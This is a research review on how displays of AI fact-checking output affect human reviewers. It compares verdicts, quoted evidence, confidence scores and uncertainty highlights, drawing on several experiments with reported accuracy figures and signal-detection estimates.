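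The diagram helped one participant notice a loss of uncertainty that would be easy to miss in the text. Early in its trace for a question about a baseball player's statistics, the model hedged a figure with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as though it were settled, without any new evidence. The participant found where the doubt had disappeared by following the links back from the answer. A summary that kept only the later, confident statement would have removed the one sign that the figure needed checking.

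## Showing the verdict, the evidence or the confidence score

An AI fact-checking system produces several outputs before its final answer, and designers can choose which ones to show reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at Google DeepMind. It takes a sentence from a chatbot's reply, splits it into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and rates the sentence accurate or inaccurate. For a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the output has five parts.

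| Part | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Search results | Each search query, with links and short extracts from the pages it found |
| Evidence | Selected quotations: adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | 100 g covers more than a day's needs, so strawberries count as a good source |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

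Withholding part of the AI's output changes what the reviewer has to do. A reviewer who sees only the quotations must compare 40 mg with 58.8 mg and decide whether that makes strawberries a "good source", while one who sees the verdict can agree without comparing anything. Because the displays differ in content as well as form, an experiment comparing them tests which information helps people judge.

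### One fact-checker, ten conditions

Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence to provide the correct answer. The researchers then ran the AI 50 times per sentence and took its most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

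Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. The comparison of displays concerns these 280 sentences, which an organisation would most want to pass to people.

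The researchers divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI. The other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. Everyone could do their own research online.

| Display | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
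| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs ("debate") | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row, because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. The other five displays used different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and none significantly changed overall accuracy.

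Evidence without a verdict was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It added eight points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it added 2.5 points, which was not significant but gave no sign of harm. However, the improvement over working alone (*p* = 0.023) would not survive a strict correction for nine comparisons. Evidence alone was significantly better than the debate and the verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the display that showed everything except confidence.

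Splitting the results by whether the AI was correct is more informative than the overall ranking. If we count every judgement that matches the AI's verdict as acceptance, even when the reviewer never saw that verdict, discrimination (*d′*) is about 0.85 for people working alone, 1.18 for people shown the evidence and 0.95 for people shown everything except confidence. The corresponding values of bias (*c*) are −0.13, −0.23 and −0.60. So the quoted evidence mainly helped people tell accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, whereas the verdict and its reasons mainly made them more willing to agree with the AI. These values are approximate because they come from group averages and the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

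Quotations can remain useful when the verdict is wrong, because the system copies them word for word from web pages and may find the right passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues note that their analysis counts such a case as an AI error even though the evidence was sound. But the AI also chooses which quotations to show, which may be why the evidence helped more when the AI was right.

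It is less clear which part of the output makes people perform worse. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a verdict with a confidence score, or a verdict with evidence and reasoning, did significantly worse than the unaided group. People who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, also scored lower, but not significantly. With about 70 people per condition, this doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe.

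The advantage of withholding the verdict also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with showing evidence alone, showing everything except confidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the two displays would produce equal accuracy when the AI was right about 74% of the time, and the fuller display would be better if the AI were right more often. Jain and colleagues found that some displays outperformed evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. On the sentences where it was most confident, though, the AI alone was more accurate than people with any display.

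In the debate condition, people saw one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. The debate neither helped them when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, which suggests that many ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the system to argue both sides. Two-sided explanations looked more promising in the experiment with exam questions, where participants had no sources to consult.

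All nine displays made people slower than those who worked alone. Search results by themselves slowed people down most, probably because there was a lot to read. People who were shown evidence also took much longer than those who worked alone, perhaps because they followed the links.

### Pay and practice

To test whether more motivated reviewers would resist a wrong verdict, Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among people working alone, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But people who saw everything except confidence still did significantly worse on these sentences than people working alone for the same bonus. The benefit of evidence was also smaller with the bonus. People scored 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it, which was not a significant difference.

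Practice at fact-checking mattered more. A later round drew on the same pool of workers, who by then had done more fact-checking, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the display that showed everything, including confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). The AI's output had not changed, but its verdicts were right 60.5% of the time, so the more accurate workers were on their own, the more accuracy they could lose by agreeing with it.

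The researchers did not randomly choose which workers gained practice, so some of this change may have occurred because workers who enjoyed the task or were good at it were more likely to return.

Practice may also explain much of the paper's most striking result, a two-point gain in accuracy when workers had evidence. The researchers combined the AI and the workers by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and taking a majority vote of workers otherwise. This system was right on 89.3% of all sentences when the workers had no help and 91.3% when they had evidence. However, the group with evidence included people who had taken part in earlier experiments. In the later round, where both groups came from the more practised pool, the figures were 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

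### Passages, explanations and sources

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar trade-off with an older model, GPT-3.5. In the study, 80 online workers each judged 20 claims based on Wikipedia, which other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were false. Some participants saw ten retrieved passages, averaging 188 words each. Others saw a short explanation that the model generated from the same passages, including its verdict. The verdicts were right 78% of the time.

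| Display | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) and with explanations (74%), but people took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Compared with people who read passages, those who read explanations were 8 points more accurate when the AI was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, much as with the fullest displays in the DeepMind experiment. Someone who accepted every AI verdict without checking it would have scored 78%, higher than any of these groups.

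People shown both the explanation and the passages could check one against the other, and they spent an average of 2.7 minutes per claim. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, not significantly better than with the explanation alone. It was lower than with passages alone, though again not significantly. With 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the results are no reason to expect that adding sources will cancel the effect of a wrong verdict.

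The search that finds the passages can miss evidence. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed, and people were less accurate on those claims. Readers can also overlook evidence that is in the passages. One participant noticed only a couple of tours in them and accepted a false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. The AI's explanation, based on the same passages, listed nine tours and described the claim as unsupported.

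When participants had only the explanation, about 41% of the reasons they gave for correctly rejecting it involved a contradiction inside the text. In one case, a reader could see the contradiction without knowing anything about the subject, the American judge Charles Evans Hughes. The model rejected a true claim that he had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but its explanation said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx.

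Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied such contradictions and source links more systematically. They began by watching 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT. In the first part of the session, participants agreed with 33 of its 34 correct answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. Checking sources helped, but not always. Over the whole session, when ChatGPT was wrong, participants who had checked a source reached the right answer seven times and agreed with the wrong one four times. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake after checking the sources.

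This doesn't show that sources caused the better answers, because people chose when to look at them. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues therefore controlled what each person saw. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. Participants could follow the links but were asked not to run their own searches.

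Explanations made people more likely to agree with the assistant, whether its answer was right or wrong. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the assistant gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The questions were chosen to be hard, and people in a pilot test answered them correctly less than half the time. Sources may matter less to someone who already knows enough to doubt the answer. Contradictions are also an unreliable safeguard, because a model can make the same factual mistake in a consistent explanation.

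### What a confidence score can tell a reviewer

A confidence score is supposed to help reviewers decide how much weight to give the AI's answer. It must first be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

A reviewer can use odds to combine a calibrated confidence score with their own judgement. Suppose the AI is 80% confident that a sentence is accurate, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the reviewer has found something that makes them 75% sure it is inaccurate, which is odds of 3 to 1 the other way. If the two judgements rest on independent evidence, and accurate and inaccurate sentences are equally common to begin with, the combined odds are 4 to 3 that the sentence is accurate, or about 57%. If the reviewer were 90% sure it was inaccurate, their odds would be 9 to 1 and the combined odds would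 be 9 to 4 that it is inaccurate, so they should override the AI. If the reviewer and the AI both relied on the same web page, this calculation would count that page twice.

People don't seem to combine the information this way, which is known as Bayesian updating. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher who had given AI tools to human fact-checkers said that people consistently departed from it. The tool in that experiment displayed one number, the probability that a statement was true. A score of 95% or 5% is a confident verdict, while 50% favors neither answer, so the score can't show the AI's confidence without also revealing its verdict.

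Even a perfectly calibrated score may not help reviewers find the errors. Imagine two systems that each answer 200 questions and get 160 right.

| System | Confidence shown | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 200 answers | 40, anywhere among the 200 |
| B | 95% on 100 answers, 65% on the other 100 | 5 in the first group, 35 in the second |

A and B are both calibrated. A's score doesn't help reviewers decide what to check, whereas someone who checked only B's less confident answers would see 35 of its 40 errors. But 65 of those 100 answers are right, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the 35 wrong ones. A score for a whole answer also doesn't show where in the text the problem is, which developers hope to show by marking uncertain words.

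*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a score like A's. The paper measures how often GPT-5-mini was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. With a useless score, this would happen 50% of the time. With the best score, it happened about 81% of the time on 191 questions from a range of subjects. On 306 transcripts where the model judged whether another AI was behaving suspiciously, the best score did no better than chance, although the model's judgements were right 77% of the time. Adjusting the scores could make average confidence match average accuracy, but it could not show which judgements were wrong.

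Jain and colleagues' main comparison has a similar problem. The confidence scores for its 280 sentences all lay between 50% and 62%, so they hardly distinguished one sentence from another. The scores could still have served as a general warning, since a reviewer who reads "low (60%)" has good reason to rely on their own research. But when the AI was wrong, people shown a verdict with its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people, so the low scores evidently did not cancel the verdict's influence.

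Confidence may be more useful for deciding which cases people should review. In the DeepMind study, sending low-confidence sentences to unaided workers raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so this figure may be slightly too high. When Xu and colleagues tried a similar approach on a wider range of tasks, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. In their data, the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, and confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

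### Showing a second answer

A single verdict leaves out the AI's alternative answers. Xu and colleagues tested a display that showed GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Seeing a second answer might remind reviewers that the first could be wrong, and the second might be right. The 46 participants who saw this display worked on questions from the lowest-confidence part of each collection. The collections ranged from comprehension of long texts to graduate-level science.

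| Participants' accuracy | Without the two answers | With the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 test questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| AI right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The improvement was significant when the AI was right (*p* = 0.006) but not when it was wrong (*p* = 0.213). Participants adopted one of the AI's suggestions in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 61% of cases where it was wrong. On some questions the second suggestion was right, but participants tended to anchor on the first and discount the second.

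The suggestions helped mainly when the AI was already right. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but it isn't in the strict sense, because people who saw the suggestions did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who didn't. People shown the two answers matched the AI's accuracy of 37.7%, so the AI's developers had little reason to add a reviewer using this display. The comparison is also a little unusual because people in both groups could use the internet and other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone.

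In the examples, a suggestion seems to help when checking it is easier than finding an answer from scratch. When a question is about a long story, for instance, people can use the suggestion to work out what to look for in the text. On tedious logic problems, some people seemed to accept a wrong suggestion instead of working through the steps.

### Splitting advice by its source

Another way to break up a verdict is to show a separate verdict for each type of data. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, half of the participants saw only the overall verdict on each car's price. The others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The same model produced all three verdicts, using the photographs alone, the specifications alone and both together.

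The researchers expected people to take disagreement between the verdict based on the photographs and the one based on the specifications as a warning. To test how people responded to it, they chose cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement was no guide to whether to trust the AI.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
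|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, sources agree | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice, sources agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed right advice, sources disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice, sources disagree | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as confirmation and ignored disagreement. Across all the cars, people who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Accuracy rose by about two points, which was not significant. Prose explanations in the same experiment had a similar effect when the advice was correct but did little measurable harm when it was wrong.

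The participants had reason to trust matching verdicts. In many real systems, agreement between two sources does make a verdict more likely to be right, and the participants received no feedback showing that it didn't here. But both verdicts came from the same model and may have shared its mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisals would be. The advice was wrong for only 16 cars, eight where the sources agreed and eight where they disagreed, so the override figures are sensitive to which cars were chosen.

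### Labels, reasons and highlights

In all of these experiments, seeing a verdict changed how readily people agreed with an AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested whether this depends on expertise. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, for instance by commending effort instead of just saying "good job". Each participant judged 20 responses under each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied a label, effective or not, and in some conditions also gave written reasons or highlighted the words it identified as good praise. Its labels were right 80% of the time.

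In the table, the first figure in each cell is for tutors and the second for lay people.

| Display | Accuracy | Mistakes where the AI was wrong | Mistakes where the AI was right | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70%, 71% | 52%, 54% | 25%, 22% | 6.7, 7.2 |
| Label | 70%, 74% | 66%, 76% | 21%, 13% | 5.9, 6.9 |
| Label and reasons | 73%, 75% | 75%, 80% | 16%, 12% | 10.3, 11.9 |
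| Label and highlights | 71%, 76% | 65%, 79% | 20%, 10% | 11.1, 12.6 |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 73%, 77% | 72%, 84% | 16%, 8% | 11.9, 12.1 |

Written reasons led people to accept significantly more wrong labels and reject significantly fewer right ones. Highlights had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. Neither reasons nor highlights significantly changed overall accuracy, but both made the work considerably slower. If a manager wanted only speed and overall accuracy, showing the label alone would have been the better choice.

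The lay people accepted more wrong labels than the tutors but were more accurate overall, because they rejected fewer correct ones. A reviewer who accepted every label would have scored 80%, higher than either group under any condition.

Each person saw only four wrong labels per display, so the individual percentages are rough. The first five labels in each condition were always right, which may have encouraged people to trust the later ones. The task took seconds, so the results may not apply to reviewers who have time to look up evidence.

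### The average effect across experiments

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the broadest comparison in 2024, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Combinations did badly at spotting fake reviews, a task where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

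Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed the average performance of these human-AI combinations. In *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a commentary for designers, Clark (2024) says the results challenge the common belief that showing an AI's logic and confidence will help. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing explanations along with the AI's prediction did not improve it further.

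Large effects in opposite directions can average out to almost zero. In the DeepMind experiment, showing everything except confidence raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 17 points when the AI was wrong. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy would include only the net rise of 2.5 points.

The pooled experiments also predate most experiments with language models. The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library's summary. Across the later studies, verdicts and written reasons tend to increase acceptance, but there are too few tests of evidence without a verdict to calculate a reliable average effect.

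## Highlighting the parts that may be wrong

Developers add highlights to show reviewers which parts of an answer may be wrong, much as a spell-checker underlines misspelt words. A spell-checker can look words up in a dictionary, but software that highlights a translation or a medical summary has to estimate which words are doubtful. Reviewers waste time checking correct words that it highlights, and they may miss errors that it leaves unmarked because they assume the unmarked text is safe.

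### How software chooses what to highlight

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The highlighting method that takes the least computation marks the tokens that had a low probability when the model chose them.

A low probability often means only that several wordings would have been fine. Suppose a patient's record shows that she complained of a headache and takes ibuprofen three times a day. A model summarises this as "The patient mentioned a headache and takes ibuprofen twice daily." The probabilities below are invented.

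| Word | Probability | Highlighted if below 50%? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentioned | 22% | Yes | Yes |
| headache | 96% | No | Yes |
| twice | 91% | No | No |

The highlighted word had a low probability because the model could equally have written "reported", "described" or "had". "Twice daily" is a stock phrase in medical writing, so "twice" is a likely word even when the record gives a different frequency. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted word will find nothing wrong and approve the wrong dose.

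In *QE4PE*, a study of professional translators, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a translation model ten times with random parts of its network switched off, then highlighted the words whose probability varied most between runs. These highlights matched human translators' edits much more closely than plain probabilities did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 for plain probabilities. A single translator's edits scored about 0.54 when compared with the consensus of three.

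Another method highlights the parts of the output that people are predicted to edit. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had programmers correct several pieces of AI-written code, with six people working on each piece. The researchers then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. One piece of code was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The predicted-edit method highlighted only that "0". Highlights based on token probabilities missed it and marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

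A third method uses a separate model to find errors. XCOMET, which was trained on translation errors that people had marked, labels stretches of text as minor or major errors. A model can also write a corrected version, and the software can highlight where it differs from the original.

Software can also use highlights to link an answer to its source. The language model tags the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them, and the screen shows each matching pair in the same colour. These highlights show where a statement came from, not whether it is in doubt, but a reader could easily mistake them for a sign that the statement is right.

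### Code completions

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights with 30 programmers, who had ten minutes to fix the AI's code in each of three short Python tasks. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens and one with highlights on tokens that were predicted to be edited. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code. Programmers could run tests on their code at any time.

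| | No highlights | Low-probability highlights | Predicted-edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were about 10% faster with predicted-edit highlights than with low-probability ones, a statistically significant difference. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was smaller and fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.066). Accuracy did not differ significantly, though it was highest with predicted-edit highlights on all three tasks. Because many people ran out of time, the share of tests passed partly measures speed.

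Programmers left many highlighted tokens unchanged. When low-probability tokens were highlighted, programmers left 74% of them unchanged, compared with 77% without highlights. Highlighting the tokens predicted to be edited had more effect, reducing the share left unchanged from 54% to 35%.

This was close to a best case for predicted edits, because the highlights were based on people's corrections to the same code. A general tool would have to learn from edits to other programs. Even so, the programmers rated the highlights only neutral on average. Some said that a highlight didn't show whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

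### Translation

Professional translators often edit machine translations, so accurate highlights could save them time. QE4PE involved 42 translators, 24 of whom took part in the main comparison, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. In each language, three translators worked with each of four displays: no highlights, uncertainty highlights from the translation model, error-detector highlights from XCOMET, and best-case highlights based on the consensus of earlier human edits. Six other translators had made those edits, and the remaining 12 judged quality afterwards.

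None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Compared with their later work without highlights, about two-thirds of the translators who had used them were up to twice as slow on medical abstracts, and about two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical text led to slow terminology checks, while those in social media posts often marked style problems that were quick to fix.

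Overall quality scores were similar across the displays, but the number of major errors left in a sample of the edited texts varied considerably.

| Major errors left in the sample | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 39 |
| No highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Consensus highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |
| Error-detector highlights | 28 | 30 |

Consensus highlights did best in Italian and worst in Dutch, while uncertainty highlights did the reverse. Differences between individual translators could explain this, since each figure for edited text averages only three people. Italian translators also edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while Dutch translators edited about a third less. Sarti and colleagues attribute this difference partly to culture, but it too could come from differences between individual translators.

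The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the texts. Translators fixed 44% of them without highlights, 63% with consensus highlights and 60% with each of the other two kinds. The results by type of error are averages of the published figures for individual errors.

| Planted error | No highlights | Consensus | Uncertainty | Error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acronym (4 errors) | 4% | 46% | 38% | 29% |
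| Wrong or swapped numbers (2) | 42% | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Reversed meaning (2) | 58% | 58% | 50% | 67% |
| Names and titles (3) | 61% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong term (1) | 67% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| Added text (1) | 100% | 100% | 83% | 50% |

The gain is clearest for acronyms. A wrong acronym looks much like a right one, so translators have little reason to check it unless something draws their attention to it. Six translators saw each error with each display, so the results in rows with only one or two errors could easily change with different participants.

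Most translators nevertheless said the highlights didn't help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They considered them fairly accurate but not generally useful, even when the highlights came from other translators. Several found them distracting. Translators using the error detector changed only about a quarter of the highlighted text.

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, tried giving translators a correction as well as a highlight. Eight professional translators each edited eight texts from English into Dutch, two with each of four displays. One display had no highlights and another had highlights from XCOMET. A third highlighted the places where a language model's corrected version differed from the original. The last used those same highlights and also showed the correction when the translator pointed at one.

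| Display | Planted errors fixed | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Accuracy of the help (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Error-detector highlights | 90.6% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Highlights from corrections | 90.6% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, with corrections shown | 84.4% | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Speed and overall quality did not differ significantly between the displays. Six of the eight translators thought the suggested corrections had made them faster, but only two thought the highlights alone had. Translators accepted about half of the corrections, with individual rates from 27% to 77%.

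Translators rated the tool higher when it showed corrections, but they did not fix more of the planted errors than with highlights alone. The percentages correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 errors out of 32, so the two-error difference between highlights with and without corrections could be due to chance. Most translators again said that the highlights had made no difference to the errors they found, although they had missed more than a third of the planted errors without highlights.

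XCOMET found only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and the correcting model found only 10. The researchers added the missing highlights by hand to test whether correctly placed highlights help. A working tool wouldn't have this advantage, so the results don't show what happens to an error that the software misses.

### Highlights that show where facts came from

Linking an answer to its source can make checking faster but less effective. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had 63 students judge whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student had up to two minutes to check each of ten answers, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the model's step-by-step reasoning with coloured links between facts in the question and facts in the answer, and the other saw the same text without colours.

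| | Plain reasoning | Highlighted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but students accepted 45% of wrong answers, up from 28%. Based on the group averages, discrimination (*d′*) falls from about 1.39 to 1.14 and the response criterion (*c*) falls from −0.11 to −0.45. Most of the change was therefore a greater readiness to accept answers, with some loss in the ability to tell right from wrong. Accuracy varied widely between students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

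The colours could have this effect even when every link is correct. If a question says that a shop sold 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday and asks for the total, an answer can highlight both numbers and then subtract them instead of adding. Someone checking the colours will find nothing wrong, because both numbers match the question and the error is in the choice of operation.

If both rates stayed the same, the highlights would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also estimate that highlights would improve accuracy overall in practice, because models are usually right. In the tutoring experiment, by contrast, highlighting the words the AI labeled as good praise had no significant effect on either kind of mistake.

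Highlights can save time without an obvious drawback when the task is to find information. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw highlights on the words that most influenced that summary, and others saw both or neither. Highlights alone reduced the time by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and the combination saved less time than highlights alone.

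That result provides little evidence about catching errors, because the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had judged fit to publish, and the questions were about the complaints themselves. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which two legal editors checked AI summaries for mistakes. Their average time per document fell from 148 to 83 seconds with the same kind of highlights. The editors had to submit acceptable work with or without highlights, so the study couldn't measure whether they missed more mistakes with them.

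### Uncertainty about a word, a claim or the whole answer

The more precisely a display marks what is uncertain, the less text a reviewer should need to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who used a language model to help them answer eight hard medical questions. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in each answer or search the web.

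A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw the answer broken into a diagram of claims for and against the conclusion, with a score for each (the relation level). The last group saw each word on a red background, with darker red for less probable words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
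|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each relation | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI, the opposite of what a warning should do. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Because agreement rose in both cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People may have agreed more because most words in fluent text have a high probability, so a wrong answer can appear with very little red highlighting.

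People checked outside sources less often when they saw the relation-level diagram. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of outside sources to judge reliability. The diagram would be a poor substitute, because the same model produced both the answer and the scores, and such scores are often overconfident.

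The experiment compares three realistic designs, but it can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in results, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the scores in the other two displays came from asking the model how uncertain it was. One display was a heat map, one a diagram and one a bar.

Colour highlighting helped people in an experiment where it reliably marked the incorrect number. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to use a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers, a second saw numbers with a token probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, and a third also saw the remaining numbers highlighted in green.

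In the last of three tasks, the tool tended to give a Toyota's cargo space with the rear seats up when asked for the space with them down. Of the people who saw plain answers, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting alone and 58% of those who saw red and green. On the two easier tasks, accuracy was high with all three displays. Ratings of the tool were slightly lower with colours, but the differences were not significant.

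People improved mainly because they searched again. In the last task, 19 people in the plain group and 31 in the coloured groups began by asking for the complete comparison. Two of the 19 then asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of the 31.

The researchers set up the experiment so that the colours would work well. They gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one in the last task, so wrong numbers tended to appear in red and a second search would normally return the right ones. The experiment shows that people will act on a good warning, but not how they would respond to a wrong number highlighted in green.

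### Errors outside the highlights

A tool that highlights most errors could still do harm if reviewers stopped reading everything else. Let *s* be the share of errors that the software highlights, *f* the share of highlighted errors that reviewers catch, and *u* the share of unhighlighted errors that they catch. They then catch

*s*·*f* + (1 − *s*)·*u*

of all errors. The highlights help if this is higher than the share that reviewers would catch without them.

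In van Tellingen and colleagues' study, translators caught 62.5% of planted errors without highlights and 90.6% when the errors were highlighted. XCOMET found 11 of the 16 errors. If translators using its highlights caught 90.6% of those 11 and 62.5% of the other five, they would catch roughly 82% overall. They would have to miss virtually every unhighlighted error before the highlights reduced the total they caught.

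With a weaker detector, a much smaller drop in the catch rate for unhighlighted errors would cancel the benefit. If the detector highlighted only 30% of the errors, the benefit would disappear once the catch rate for the rest fell from 62.5% to about 50%. These figures treat all errors as equally serious and equally hard to find. If the software misses mainly subtle errors, the average would not show that reviewers were missing more of them.

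It is harder to establish whether *u* falls at all. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, there is no sign that highlights made programmers edit the unhighlighted code less. Programmers left 87% of unhighlighted tokens unchanged when they had predicted-edit highlights, and 79% of all tokens unchanged when they had none. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the predicted-edit method would have highlighted, which people are especially likely to change. The published rates imply that these tokens made up about 23% of the code. If they are excluded, programmers without highlights also left about 87% of tokens unchanged.

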